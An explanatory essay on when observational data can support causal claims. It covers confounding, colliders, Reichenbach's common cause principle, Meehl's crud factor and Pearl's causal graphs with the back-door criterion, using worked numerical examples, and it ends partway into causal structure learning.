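# Correlation, causation and mechanism: what it takes to support a causal claim from observational data

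## Correlation and causation, and why they come apart

Two variables are correlated if learning the value of one changes the odds on the other. One variable causes another if changing the first would change the second. People who make decisions usually want to know about causation, but the records they have mostly show correlation. For example, a health survey records who drinks coffee and who has heart disease, but the investigator doesn't assign how much coffee each person drinks. Data are called observational when, as here, the investigator did not assign the supposed cause. Statisticians, epidemiologists, economists and philosophers of science have all studied when such data can support a causal claim. They often worked separately, but they share a handful of definitions.

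### The basic definitions

Two events A and B correlate when the probability that both occur differs from the product of their separate probabilities: P(A and B) ≠ P(A) × P(B). Two variables correlate when this holds for at least one pair of their values. The relation need not be linear. For example, a household may use a lot of electricity on very cold and very hot days and little in between. The linear correlation coefficient r between temperature and electricity use can then be near zero, even though temperature predicts use very well.

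Correlations are specific to a population, and they can appear or disappear within a subgroup. A and B are correlated conditional on a third variable C if they are dependent among cases with the same value of C. In *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, the philosopher Williamson (2019) says that medical researchers need to demonstrate this conditional form. He also distinguishes the correlation that researchers observe in a sample from the genuine correlation, if any, in the population from which the sample was drawn.

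A stock example of the gap between correlation and causation, also used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020), is the barometer. Storms are rare on most days but common after the mercury in a barometer has dropped, so P(storm | low mercury), the probability of a storm on days when the mercury is low, is high. This is because falling air pressure both lowers the mercury and brings the storm. If somebody drew mercury out of the tube by hand every morning, the air pressure would not change, and storms would be as frequent as before. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation P(storm | do(low mercury)) for the probability of a storm under such an intervention, where do(x) means setting a variable to x from outside. In general, P(y | x) describes the cases in which X already equals x, while P(y | do(x)) describes what would follow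 if someone set X to x in every case.

Statisticians usually define a causal effect through potential outcomes. Each person has an outcome Y(1) that would follow if they took some treatment and an outcome Y(0) that would follow if they did not. The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe it, since a person either takes the treatment or doesn't, and so most studies aim at the average effect in a population. Take an invented town where 1,000 people have colds and a cough syrup is on sale:

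| | Bad cold (500 people) | Mild cold (500 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Days of coughing without the syrup | 8 | 4 |
| Days of coughing with the syrup | 7 | 3 |
| People who choose to take it | 400 | 100 |

People who take the syrup cough for 6.2 days on average, and people who leave it alone for 4.8. Taking syrup correlates with longer coughs, although the syrup shortens every single cough by a day. Writing X = 1 for taking it and E for an average, the observed difference splits into two parts:

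E[Y | X=1] − E[Y | X=0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X=1] + (E[Y(0) | X=1] − E[Y(0) | X=0])

The first term on the right is the effect among the takers, −1 day. The bracket is the difference that would have existed if nobody had taken the remedy, which is 7.2 days for the takers minus 4.8 for the others, or +2.4. The two terms add up to the misleading +1.4. Severity is a confounder, a common cause of the supposed cause and the outcome. If sicker people had been somewhat less likely to take the remedy, the two terms would have cancelled and there would have been no correlation, so a missing correlation does not rule out an effect either.

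If a coin decides who gets the syrup, each group gets about the same number of bad colds and about the same number of mild ones. The bracket is then zero on average, and the syrup group coughs for 5 days and the other group for 6, so the difference equals the true effect. A study that assigns the supposed cause by chance is a randomised trial. Because the coin toss is unrelated to severity, or to anything about the patients that nobody thought to measure, the people who receive the syrup are a fair sample of everybody, and P(y | x) equals P(y | do(x)). A single run of tosses can still put too many bad colds in one group, but this risk shrinks as the trial grows. Without a coin, the analyst can compare bad colds only with bad colds and mild with mild. This also gives −1, but only because severity is the sole confounder in this town and someone recorded it.

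### What else can produce a correlation

Williamson lists thirteen explanations for an observed correlation between A and B, one of which is that A causes B. Some of the others are reasons to doubt that A and B are correlated in the population.

Chance is the simplest reason that two things can be correlated without a causal link. Two fair coins tossed together ten times will match at least eight times in about one run in eighteen, and a small study can produce the same kind of coincidence. Testing many outcomes makes such coincidences more likely. A researcher who tests twenty unrelated outcomes at the usual 5 per cent threshold has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false positive. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu, Harrison and colleagues, 2025) counted 341 papers that each linked a single predictor to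 a health condition using one American survey, the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES). About 4 a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, and 190 appeared in roughly the first nine months of 2024. The papers did not correct for false discoveries, and a correction by one team would not have accounted for other teams' searches of the same data.

In other cases the correlation is real but the causal interpretation is wrong. The supposed effect may be the cause. In *Why Correlation Usually ≠ Causation*, the essayist Gwern retells a story about a weight-training author who noticed that thin secretaries sat more upright than fat ones and advised his own secretary to lose weight by sitting up straight. Body weight probably affects posture more than posture affects weight. A third factor, called a confounder, may also explain the correlation. For example, towns with more churches also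 have more bars, because larger towns tend to have more of both.

Two independent variables can become correlated when a study includes only cases that share a value of a collider, which is a common effect of both variables. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* gives the example of an ear, nose and throat clinic. Suppose one person in ten has an ear infection, one in ten has a throat infection, the two are independent, and everyone with either infection goes to the clinic while nobody else does. Then one in ten patients with an ear infection also has a throat infection, compared with all the patients without an ear infection. Volunteering can also create this kind of selection. *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* gives the example of gene banks, where genes may influence who signs up, making participation a collider regardless of how many people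 enrol.

Holding a confounder fixed removes a spurious correlation, while holding a collider fixed creates one, but loose definitions don't distinguish them. In *Addressing threats to validity in large dataset research*, Yoo and Ioannidis (2026) define a confounder as a variable associated with exposure and outcome but not on the causal pathway between them. A collider, which is a common effect of the exposure and outcome, also fits this definition.

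Measurement can also produce a correlation without causation. Yoo and Ioannidis mention studies that pool one group of children whose parents reported asthma with another group whose doctors diagnosed it. If only the first group lives in cities, and parents report asthma more readily than doctors diagnose it, air pollution will correlate with asthma in the pooled data whether or not it causes asthma. Randomised trials can have a similar problem when staff know who received the treatment and examine or care for those patients differently.

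Some correlations have almost no causal basis. Two quantities can rise over the same decades for unrelated reasons, as coeliac disease and HIV did in Williamson's example. Phthisis, consumption and scrofula are correlated in old records because all three words refer to tuberculosis. A hospital's emergency admissions correlate with its total admissions because the total includes them.

### The common cause principle and its exceptions

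Reverse causation and confounding both put a cause behind the correlation, only a different one from the cause claimed. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach made a general principle of this in *The Direction of Time*, which appeared in 1956, after his death. If A and B are positively correlated and neither causes the other, he held, then an earlier event C causes both, and C satisfies four conditions:

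- P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)
- P(A and B | not C) = P(A | not C) × P(B | not C)
- P(A | C) > P(A | not C)
- P(B | C) > P(B | not C)

The two equations mean that A and B are independent once one knows whether C happened. In Reichenbach's phrase, C screens A off from B. His example is a travelling theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the food is tainted one night in ten, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after tainted food and 0.1 otherwise. Each is then ill on 17 per cent of nights. If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on 2.9 per cent of nights, but both are ill on 7.3 per cent. The common cause accounts for the whole excess but not for every joint illness, since the food was fine on about one in eight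 of the nights when both were ill.

The principle has exceptions, so a genuine correlation does not guarantee a causal connection. A dart that lands in a small circle has also landed in any larger circle drawn around it, so the two events are correlated, but if the throw is truly random, no earlier event screens one off from the other. Defenders reply that the principle concerns only distinct events, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats an exact definition of "distinct" as an unsolved problem. Entangled particles in quantum physics are another much-discussed exception.

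The case that bears most on ordinary data comes from the philosopher Elliott Sober. In *Venetian sea levels, British bread prices* (2001), he argued that any two independent processes that rise steadily will correlate. His figures cover eight years:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level in Venice | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 |
| Price of bread in Britain | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 20 |

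The sea level in the lagoon is above its average in four of the eight years, and the price of bread is above its average in the same four. If the two were independent, we would expect both to be above average in only two of the eight years. Nobody believes that the sea level determines the price of bread, or that some third factor drives both.

In a reassessment also called *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*, the philosopher Iñaki San Pedro sets out the main attempts to defend the principle. Kevin Hoover distinguishes an association in a sample from a correlation in the probability model behind it. Successive years are not independent draws from a stable distribution, because a high sea this year makes a high sea next year likely. On his view, the eight years therefore reveal no underlying probabilities, and the principle does not apply. Daniel Steel accepts the correlation and derives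 it from mixing, since two variables that are independent within an early period and within a late one become dependent when the periods are pooled. San Pedro objects that Sober simply stipulates the absence of a common cause. He cites a theorem by Hofer-Szabó and colleagues that one can always enlarge a probability model to contain events meeting Reichenbach's four conditions. But an event that exists only as a mathematical addition to a model need not correspond to anything in Venice or London, so the theorem gives his objection limited support.

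Hoover's reply seems right about the sample, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, a rule that excludes time series would also exclude many of the examples that made the principle attractive. The theatre troupe, for instance, produces a time series because actors' illnesses last for days. Reiss (2007), in *Time series, nonsense correlations and the principle of the common cause*, finds problems both with attempts to explain the counterexample away and with the claim that it makes no practical difference. Much of the data in economics and public health consists of series that drift upwards or downwards for decades. A correlation between the levels of two such series is weak evidence of any causal link, direct or shared, until researchers account for the trends.

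### How common are correlations without an effect?

The psychologist Paul Meehl (1990), in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, thought that correlations between variables were close to universal in his field. He called this background level of correlation the "crud factor" and illustrated it with a 1966 questionnaire in which some 57,000 final-year high school students in Minnesota described their families, schooling, hobbies and plans. Meehl and his colleague David Lykken cross-tabulated 15 of the variables, and all 105 pairwise relationships were statistically significant. When they split hobbies and school clubs into separate items, they had 45 variables, and 92 per cent of the 990 pairwise relationships were significant. For example, Baptist students were more likely than Lutherans to enjoy dancing, and Lutherans of one synod were more likely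 than those of another to play an instrument or sing.

With so many students, these correlations are not sampling accidents. Meehl's explanation is that any trait has many causes in a person's genes and upbringing, and that those causes correlate with one another. He exempted pure experiments, which don't study the traits that people bring with them.

Meehl then worked out how this affects tests of a theory. Suppose the average correlation between variables in some field is 0.30, and a psychologist picks two variables at random, guesses the direction of their relation and calls the guess a prediction. People in the upper and lower halves of the first variable differ on it by about 1.6 standard deviations on average, so they differ by about 0.48 standard deviations on the second. With 37 people in each group, which Meehl took as typical, a significance test detects a difference of that size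 about 64 per cent of the time. Half of those results are in the guessed direction, so a theory with no truth in it would pass about one test in three.

The 0.30 was an assumption, though Meehl could point to personality and interest questionnaires whose scales correlate at 0.35 to 0.40. Correlations outside questionnaires seem weaker. *An atlas of exposome–phenome associations in health and disease risk* (Patel, Ioannidis and Manrai, 2026) used twenty years of NHANES data to relate 619 exposures, such as pollutants and nutrients, to 305 bodily traits. After adjustment for age, sex, income, education and ethnicity, 5 per cent of 123,774 pairs passed a very strict significance threshold and 12 per cent passed a looser one. The median absolute correlation between pairs of exposures was 0.05. If 0.05 replaces 0.30 in Meehl's calculation, the empty theory passes about 6 per cent of the time,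 just above the nominal 5. With 10,000 people in each group, however, it passes half the time. Meehl's point still holds in large samples even where correlations are tiny, because a test of whether a correlation is exactly zero has almost no power to tell a true theory from a false one.

The atlas also shows how far confounding can mislead. Patel and colleagues compared 5,194 of the significant associations with their unadjusted versions and found that 932, or 18 per cent, had changed sign. Being heavier, for example, was associated with more cadmium in the blood before adjustment and less after it. *Making Big Data Useful for Health Care*, a conference summary, describes an analysis of Swedish registries in which almost a third of 560 drugs, each examined in isolation, were associated with a higher risk of cancer, which is probably too many for all of them to be carcinogenic.

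Gwern offers a general reason to expect most correlations not to be causal. A and B may be correlated because A causes B, B causes A, or something else causes both. People tend to treat these explanations as equally likely, but the third covers many possible causes. A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, with no cycles, and for a field like biology it will have hundreds of nodes. A affects B only if a chain of arrows, all pointing the same way, leads from A to B. But the two can also be correlated because they share an ancestor, a variable with a chain of arrows leading to each. As the graph grows, routes through shared ancestors multiply faster than causal routes, so Gwern expects the share of correlated pairs that are also causal to fall towards zero.

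He admits he cannot prove it. Ilya Shpitser, a researcher in causal inference whom he asked, formalized the idea. In his version, A structurally causes B if a path of arrows leads from A to B, and the two are structurally dependent if any path without a collider joins them. No path of arrows from A to B contains a collider, so causal pairs can never outnumber correlated ones. Shpitser agreed that there are far more paths for correlation than for causation, but he knew of nobody who had worked out the exact numbers.

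The share of pairs that are causal depends on the shape of the graph, and counting paths does not determine it. If one variable affects 99 others and there are no other effects, all 4,950 pairs correlate but only 99 of them, 2 per cent, are causal. In a single chain of 100 variables, each affecting the next, every pair is causal in one direction. This is also true of the densest possible graph, in which an arrow joins every two variables. Gwern's conclusion therefore does not follow from size and density alone. It also requires real networks to look more like the hub than the chain, which is plausible in medicine and social science but remains an assumption. Path counts also do not measure the strength of a link. As Shpitser noted, a pair may have a weak causal link and a much stronger confounded one.

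Gwern also treats the pair of variables as if it were drawn at random, but researchers usually choose pairs for a reason. They often know which variable came first, which rules out reverse causation. Gwern also allows that a correlation large by the standards of its field deserves more credit, since it leaves less room for confounding. His reasoning works best as advice to start with a low expectation that a correlation dredged from a big dataset reflects a causal effect.

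### Why more data does not help

Electronic health records and national biobanks now hold information on millions of people, but the amount of data does not by itself show which correlations are causal. A larger sample reduces random error, which shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, so a hundredfold increase in people cuts it to about a tenth. It does not reduce bias from confounding, selection or faulty measurement, which leaves the analyst with what Yoo and Ioannidis call "precision without validity".

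One of their simulations tested ten candidate predictors of an outcome: two with substantial effects, two with trivial effects, two with no effect that shared a hidden cause with the outcome, and four unconnected to it. With 1,000 people, only the predictors with substantial effects stood out consistently. With a million, the trivial and confounded predictors looked almost as statistically significant as those with substantial effects. Another simulation misclassified 30 per cent of unexposed people as exposed and 40 per cent of exposed people as unexposed. The estimated effect was too small, and adding people narrowed the interval around the estimate without correcting it.

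Adjusting for more variables does not reliably remove bias either. In a further simulation, the true effect was 2.05 and the raw estimate was 2.8. Adjusting for the main confounder lowered the estimate to about 2.4, and adding four more variables barely changed it while making it less precise. Large databases also contain many colliders and intermediate steps between cause and outcome, and software that selects variables by how well they predict cannot distinguish these from confounders. Yoo and Ioannidis built the errors into their simulations, so the results show how bias behaves as data grow, but not how much bias a given database contains.

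Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, estimated how much a small reporting bias reduced the accuracy of a large survey of voting intentions in the 2016 American presidential election. The correlation between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it to the survey was only about −0.005. Meng calculated that this was enough to make 2.3 million such responses no more accurate for estimating Trump's vote share than a simple random sample of about 400. Estimating a causal effect is harder than estimating a vote share because it requires the right comparison as well as the right sample. Where nobody can measure the confounders or check the measurements, Yoo and Ioannidis advise researchers to accept that a large dataset cannot answer the question.

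## What causal graphs reveal once the structure is assumed

Adjusting for severity gave the right answer about the cough syrup, but adjusting for a collider would have given a wrong one. Both kinds of variable correlate with the supposed cause and the outcome, so an analyst can't tell them apart from correlations alone. Causal graphs give a rule for choosing which variables to adjust for, provided the analyst knows, or is willing to assume, which variables directly affect which others.

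### Structural equations and their graph

In the 1920s the geneticist Sewall Wright began to combine equations with diagrams. If x is the severity of a disease and y the severity of one of its symptoms, he would write

y = βx + u

where u stands for everything else that affects the symptom. Algebra lets anyone rearrange this as x = (y − u)/β, which seems to make the disease depend on the symptom. Wright therefore drew an arrow from X to Y to fix the direction. His formula is a structural equation, meaning that it states how one variable depends on its direct causes.

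Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, drops the straight line and lets the functions take any shape. A model with three variables might be:

- z = f(u₁)
- x = g(z, u₂)
- y = h(x, u₃)

The u terms are background factors that the analyst leaves unexplained and assumes to be independent of one another. The graph has an arrow from each variable on the right of an equation to the variable on its left, which here gives Z → X → Y. Drawing an arrow assumes little, since the effect can be any size, including zero. The stronger assumptions are in the missing arrows, each of which rules out a direct effect. In this graph, no arrow runs from Z to Y, so changing Z while holding X fixed would leave Y unchanged. Assuming that the background factors are independent also rules out any cause outside the graph that two variables share. An analyst who suspects such a cause has to add it to the graph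 as an unmeasured variable.

An intervention do(x) replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves all the other equations unchanged. In the graph, this removes the arrows into X but keeps the arrows from X to other variables. For example, someone who draws mercury out of a barometer by hand replaces the equation that relates the mercury level to air pressure. The equation for storms is unchanged and does not include the mercury level, so the intervention does not affect storms.

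### Chains, forks and colliders

A path between two variables is any sequence of arrows that joins them, whichever way the arrows point. Each variable along the way sits in one of three patterns:

| Pattern | Arrows | X and Y in the whole population | X and Y among cases with the same Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | X → Z → Y | Usually correlated | Independent |
| Fork | X ← Z → Y | Usually correlated | Independent |
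| Collider | X → Z ← Y | Independent | Usually correlated |

Suppose fumigating a field kills eelworms, and fewer eelworms mean more oats. If fumigation affects the crop only in this way, fumigated plots yield no more than unfumigated plots with the same number of surviving eelworms. Air pressure, the mercury level in a barometer and storms form a fork, because air pressure affects both of the others. Among days with the same pressure, the mercury level doesn't help predict storms.

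Attendance at the ear, nose and throat clinic is a collider because ear infections and throat infections both cause it. The two kinds of infection are independent in the whole population but correlate negatively among the clinic's patients.

Conditioning on an effect of a collider has a similar but usually weaker result. Among people who had paid a bill from the clinic, the two infections would also correlate negatively, because everyone who paid had been a patient.

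### d-separation and the causal Markov condition

Longer paths combine these patterns, and one blocked point is enough to block the whole path. In plain words, a variable in the middle of a chain or fork lets correlation through until the analyst conditions on it. A collider stops correlation until the analyst conditions on it or on one of its effects. Pearl's formal definition says that a set of variables S blocks a path if the path contains at least one of the following:

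- a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in S
- a collider that is not in S and has no descendant in S

A variable's descendants are all the variables you can reach from it by following the arrows forward. If a set of variables S blocks every path between X and Y, then S d-separates them (the "d" is for "directional"), and X and Y are independent conditional on S. This holds for every distribution that equations with that graph can produce, whatever the functions are.

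An open path allows a correlation but does not guarantee one, because the associations along two open paths can cancel. This would happen in the cough syrup town if sicker people avoided the syrup to just the right degree. The assumption that no such cancellation occurs is called faithfulness, and it matters mainly to people who try to infer a graph's arrows from data.

The causal Markov condition is a closely related statement about single variables. Once we know a variable's direct causes, nothing else tells us more about it except its own effects. Formally, if pa(i) stands for the values of the direct causes, or parents, of variable Vᵢ, then

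P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | pa(1)) × … × P(vₙ | pa(n))

Under the causal Markov condition, the joint distribution for the chain Z → X → Y is P(z, x, y) = P(z) P(x | z) P(y | x). Reichenbach's screening off is the special case in which two variables share one parent and have no other connection. Pearl treats the condition as a theorem for graphs that have no cycles and whose background factors are independent. It can fail for a graph that leaves out a common cause, because the background factors may then be dependent.

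A causal graph can be partly tested against data. Z → X → Y implies that Z and Y are independent conditional on X, so if they are correlated among cases with the same X, the graph is wrong. But Z ← X → Y implies the same independence, so passing the test does not establish which way the arrows point.

### The back-door criterion and the adjustment formula

Suppose Z affects both X and Y, and X affects Y. The Markov condition gives

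P(z, x, y) = P(z) P(x | z) P(y | x, z)

Setting X from outside deletes the equation for X, and the factor P(x | z) disappears with it:

P(z, y | do(x)) = P(z) P(y | x, z)

Adding up over the values of Z leaves the adjustment formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | x, z) P(z)

Ordinary conditioning gives P(y | x) = Σz P(y | x, z) P(z | x), which differs from the adjustment formula only in its weights. Conditioning weights each value of Z by how common it is among people with X = x, while the adjustment formula weights it by how common it is in the whole population.

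Real graphs have more variables, and Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, gave a test for which of them to use. A back-door path from X to Y is a path that begins with an arrow pointing into X. A set of variables S satisfies the back-door criterion if

1. no variable in S is a descendant of X, and
2. S blocks every back-door path from X to Y.

The adjustment formula then holds with S in place of Z. To see why, start from an identity that is true of any S:

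P(y | do(x)) = Σs P(y | do(x), s) P(s | do(x))

Nothing in S is an effect of X, so setting X does not change the distribution of S, and P(s | do(x)) = P(s). Because S blocks the back-door paths, any remaining correlation between X and Y among people with the same s comes from the effect of X, so P(y | do(x), s) = P(y | x, s). Substituting both gives the formula.

The parents of X always satisfy the criterion, but a smaller or more convenient set often does too. Every level of S must also contain people with each value of X, or there is nobody to compare. If no measured set satisfies the criterion, the effect may still be identifiable by other means, such as the front-door formula, which uses a measured intermediate step.

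### A treatment that looks harmful

Take 1,000 patients, half of them severely ill. Doctors treat 80 per cent of the severe cases and 20 per cent of the mild ones, with these results:

| | Severe | Mild | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 200 of 400 recover (50%) | 90 of 100 recover (90%) | 290 of 500 recover (58%) |
| Untreated | 40 of 100 recover (40%) | 320 of 400 recover (80%) | 360 of 500 recover (72%) |

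Treatment looks harmful in the raw comparison, where treated patients do 14 percentage points worse than untreated patients. Yet they do 10 points better among both severe and mild cases. The treated group does worse overall because four-fifths of its patients are severely ill, compared with one-fifth of the untreated group.

If severity affects both treatment and recovery and there is no other confounder, the only back-door path is treatment ← severity → recovery, and severity blocks it. Half of all patients are severe, so the formula gives:

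- P(recovery | do(treat)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.70
- P(recovery | do(don't treat)) = 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60

The treatment raises recovery by 10 points.

Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, and it occurs in real data. In *If correlation doesn't imply causation, then what does?*, Michael Nielsen gives the example of the US House vote on the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Overall, 80 per cent of Republicans and 61 per cent of Democrats supported the Act. But Democrats supported it at a higher rate within each region, by 94 per cent to 85 per cent among Northern members and by 7 per cent to zero among Southern members. Their overall rate was lower because most Southern members were Democrats. Weighting both parties by the whole House's mix of North and South gives 73 per cent support among Democrats and 64 per cent among Republicans. The difference between these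 adjusted figures estimates the effect of party only if region was the sole confounder, which is implausible for Congress.

### Why "control for everything" is wrong

Adjustment can also turn a correct estimate into a wrong one, so it is not safe to adjust for every variable in the dataset. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) illustrates this with a well-known puzzle in epidemiology. Babies whose mothers smoke die more often than other babies, but among babies with low birth weight, those whose mothers smoke die less often. Taken literally, the second comparison would mean that smoking protects small babies.

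Invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose a birth defect is equally common whether or not the mother smokes, always causes low birth weight, and kills one in five of the babies who have it. Smoking also makes low weight more common, and among babies without the defect it doubles the death rate from 0.5 to 1 per cent. Weight itself has no effect on survival.

| | 10,000 babies of smokers | 10,000 babies of non-smokers |
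|---|---|---|
| Low weight, with the defect | 200 babies, 40 deaths | 200 babies, 40 deaths |
| Low weight, without the defect | 800 babies, 8 deaths | 200 babies, 1 death |
| Normal weight | 9,000 babies, 90 deaths | 9,600 babies, 48 deaths |
| All | 138 deaths (1.38%) | 89 deaths (0.89%) |

Nothing here confounds smoking and death, so the raw difference of 0.49 percentage points is the true effect. But among low-weight babies, 4.8 per cent of smokers' babies die, compared with about 10 per cent of non-smokers' babies. This is because a small baby is more likely to have the defect if its mother doesn't smoke. Birth weight is a collider on the path smoking → weight ← defect → death, and comparing babies of the same weight opens that path. Adjusting for birth weight shrinks the estimated effect from 0.49 points to 0.08. If the analyst could record the defect, adjusting for it as well would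 block the path again.

The way data were collected can condition on a variable before any analysis begins. Cinelli and colleagues mention a puzzle from economic history in which men in nineteenth-century Britain and America seem to have become shorter while living standards and childhood nutrition improved. Much of the evidence comes from army and prison records. If height affected who enlisted, then a sample of soldiers is selected on an effect of the outcome, and it can misrepresent how nutrition affected height.

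Birth weight comes after smoking, and a common rule is to adjust only for variables that precede the supposed cause. This rule excludes the birth-weight mistake, but it doesn't exclude every collider. Suppose a researcher asks whether one person's civic engagement leads to a second person's engagement a year later, and studies only pairs of friends. Altruism may make each of them more engaged, and it may also affect whom each of them befriends. Friendship is then a collider, although it existed before anything the researcher measured, and the path is:

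first person's engagement ← first person's altruism → friendship ← second person's altruism → second person's engagement

Methodologists call the result M-bias, because the graph looks like the letter M when the two people's levels of altruism are drawn at the top. If friendship also directly raises the second person's engagement, the estimate is biased either way, because ignoring friendship leaves one back-door path open and adjusting for it opens another. Measuring the first person's altruism and adjusting for that alone would solve the problem, because every back-door path runs through it.

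In linear models with some unmeasured confounding, adjusting for a variable that affects only the treatment increases the bias. The adjustment removes variation in the treatment that was unrelated to the confounder, so the confounder accounts for a larger share of the variation that remains.

### One table, three graphs

The table of 1,000 patients supported a benefit of 10 points because severity came before treatment and affected it. If "severe" instead describes the patient's condition a week after treatment, the same numbers show that 80 per cent of treated patients were severely ill a week later, against 20 per cent of untreated patients. Severity is then a step between treatment and recovery. With no confounders there is no back-door path, so the raw comparison is correct, and the treatment lowers recovery by 14 points. Adjusting for severity would make this harm look like a benefit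 of 10 points, because the treatment does all of its harm by making people severely ill, and comparing patients of equal severity leaves out that step.

The same counts could come from an M-shaped graph. Suppose the column headed "severe" records whether the patient had seen a specialist before treatment. Worried patients are more likely to see a specialist and to ask for treatment. Patients with an undetected second illness are more likely to see a specialist and less likely to recover. The visit is therefore a collider, and neither the worry nor the second illness was recorded. If nothing confounds treatment and recovery, the raw comparison is again correct, and the treatment again does harm.

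In all three graphs, every pair of the three recorded variables is connected, so none of the graphs implies an independence that could be tested against the table, even with a million more patients. The analyst has to know from other sources what the column means, when it was filled in and what influenced it.

D'Agostino McGowan, Gerke and Barrett (2023), in *Causal inference is not just a statistics problem*, built four datasets to make this point to students. In each one, regressing Y on X gives a slope of 1, and X and Z correlate at 0.7. Plotting X against Y does not distinguish them either.

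| Role of Z | Estimate without Z | Estimate adjusting for Z | True effect of X on Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collider | 1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Confounder | 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Step between X and Y | 1 | 0 | 1 in total, all of it through Z |
| Collider in an M-shaped graph | 1 | 0.88 | 1 |

They also made versions of the datasets with each variable measured before and after the exposure. Adjusting only for the earlier measurement of Z gave the right total effect in every case except the M-shaped one, where the estimate was still 0.88. They report that many methodologists recommend adjusting for everything measured before the exposure, partly because pure M-shaped graphs are thought to be rare in practice. Greenland and Pearl (2017), in *Causal Diagrams*, also expect some of these collider biases to be small in epidemiology, because an influence that passes through several steps weakens at each one.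 In the four datasets, omitting a real confounder doubled the estimate, while adjusting for the M-shaped collider lowered it by 12 per cent. The relative size of these errors depends on coefficients that the designers chose. The methodologists' advice is less reliable than choosing adjustments from a known graph, but it seems a sensible default for someone who knows the order of events and little else.

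### What the analyst has to know

None of these calculations used the shape of the structural equations or any account of how the treatment works in the body. Pearl concludes that, in general, knowing which variables directly affect which others and which of them share unmeasured causes is enough to decide whether an effect is identifiable. If it is, the data can then be used to estimate it.

Pearl's 1995 paper applies the idea to soil fumigation, using an example from the statistician William Cochran. Farmers insist on choosing which plots to fumigate, and their choices depend on last year's eelworms, which nobody counted. Nobody counted the birds that eat the eelworms either. Pearl shows that, given the graph, the fumigant's effect on the oat crop is still identifiable if someone counts the eelworms before treatment, after treatment and at the end of the season. The formula is longer than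 the back-door adjustment, but it requires no knowledge of how the fumigant kills eelworms or how eelworms damage roots. The result would fail if something unmeasured affected both the eelworms at the end of the season and the crop.

Physical knowledge does enter earlier, though, when the graph is drawn. Pearl omits an arrow from the fumigant to the later growth of surviving eelworms because fumigants stay active for only a short time. The calculation uses only the absence of that arrow, but deciding to omit it required some knowledge of fumigants.

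### Confounders that nobody drew

The statistics journal *Biometrika* published Pearl's 1995 paper with comments from other statisticians, and much of their criticism concerned the missing arrows. Cox and Wermuth pointed out that the back-door criterion requires that observed variables block every common cause of treatment and outcome. They wrote that doubt about whether this condition holds makes epidemiologists cautious about calling a risk factor a cause, and they thought the caution wise. Freedman granted that Pearl had stated the assumptions precisely but considered the problem of validating them unsolved.

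The most concrete objection came from Rosenbaum, who used a randomised trial of clofibrate, a drug that lowers blood fats. Among patients assigned to the drug, 15 per cent of those who took it as instructed had died after five years, against 25 per cent of those who did not. Someone who drew an arrow from taking the drug to survival and assumed the two had no common cause would conclude that clofibrate saves lives. But among patients assigned to a placebo, the corresponding figures were 15 and 28 per cent, and total mortality was similar in the two arms. Patients who take their pills evidently differ from those who don't in ways that affect survival.

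Pearl replied that Rosenbaum had drawn the wrong graph. He said the right one includes an unmeasured common cause of pill-taking and survival, so the back-door criterion fails and the estimate isn't justified. He added that Rosenbaum's graph implies an independence that the trial data contradict. This reply successfully defends the mathematics, but it is less reassuring as a guide to practice. The trial's placebo group exposed the common cause clearly, and an observational study of people who take a drug has no such group.

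In the same discussion, Imbens and Rubin worried that the method could "lull the researcher into a false sense of confidence". Pearl thought the opposite more likely. He argued that readers can look at each unconnected pair of variables and ask whether the analyst has forgotten a connection, and that a critic who suspects a particular confounder can point to where it belongs. This reply seems right when the alternative is a regression with a list of control variables. Interpreting such a regression causally also assumes that nothing important is missing, but readers have to work out that assumption from the list.

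Researchers also disagreed somewhat about what an intervention is. Cox and Wermuth asked what it would mean to set a patient's diastolic (lower) blood pressure without also setting the systolic (higher) one. Pearl responded to similar worries by saying that do(x) describes a change to only one equation. If every available way of changing X has side effects, the analyst should model them as further interventions. An effect calculated for do(x) may therefore differ from the effect of any pill or policy that a government could introduce.

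Later work has relaxed some of the demands on the graph. Maathuis and Colombo (2013) extended the back-door criterion to graphs that allow for any number of hidden variables, and to cases where the analyst knows only a class of graphs that imply the same independences. Where no adjustment removes the bias, Cinelli and colleagues recommend sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst proposes limits on the strength of unmeasured influences and calculates how far influences within those limits could move the estimate. The limits are also causal assumptions, and Pearl called the dependence on such assumptions the basic limitation of his methods, since analysts usually cannot test them with observational data.

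## Can the causal structure be learned from data alone?

Three different graphs fitted the table of 1,000 patients because every pair of its variables was connected. A table is more informative when some of its variables are independent of one another, because fewer graphs fit it, and those that do may all have a given arrow pointing in the same direction. Since the 1980s, researchers in philosophy, statistics and computer science have used this fact to build algorithms that take in a table of data and return arrows, without anyone having to know how any of the causes produces its effect.

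### How independences can reveal direction

Suppose three variables form a chain, X → Z → Y. Their joint distribution is P(x) P(z | x) P(y | z). Since P(x) P(z | x) equals P(z) P(x | z), we can also write the joint distribution as P(z) P(x | z) P(y | z), which is the formula for the fork X ← Z → Y. A similar step gives the reversed chain, X ← Z ← Y. All three graphs can produce exactly the same distributions, so no sample can distinguish them. In all three, X and Y are independent among cases with the same Z.

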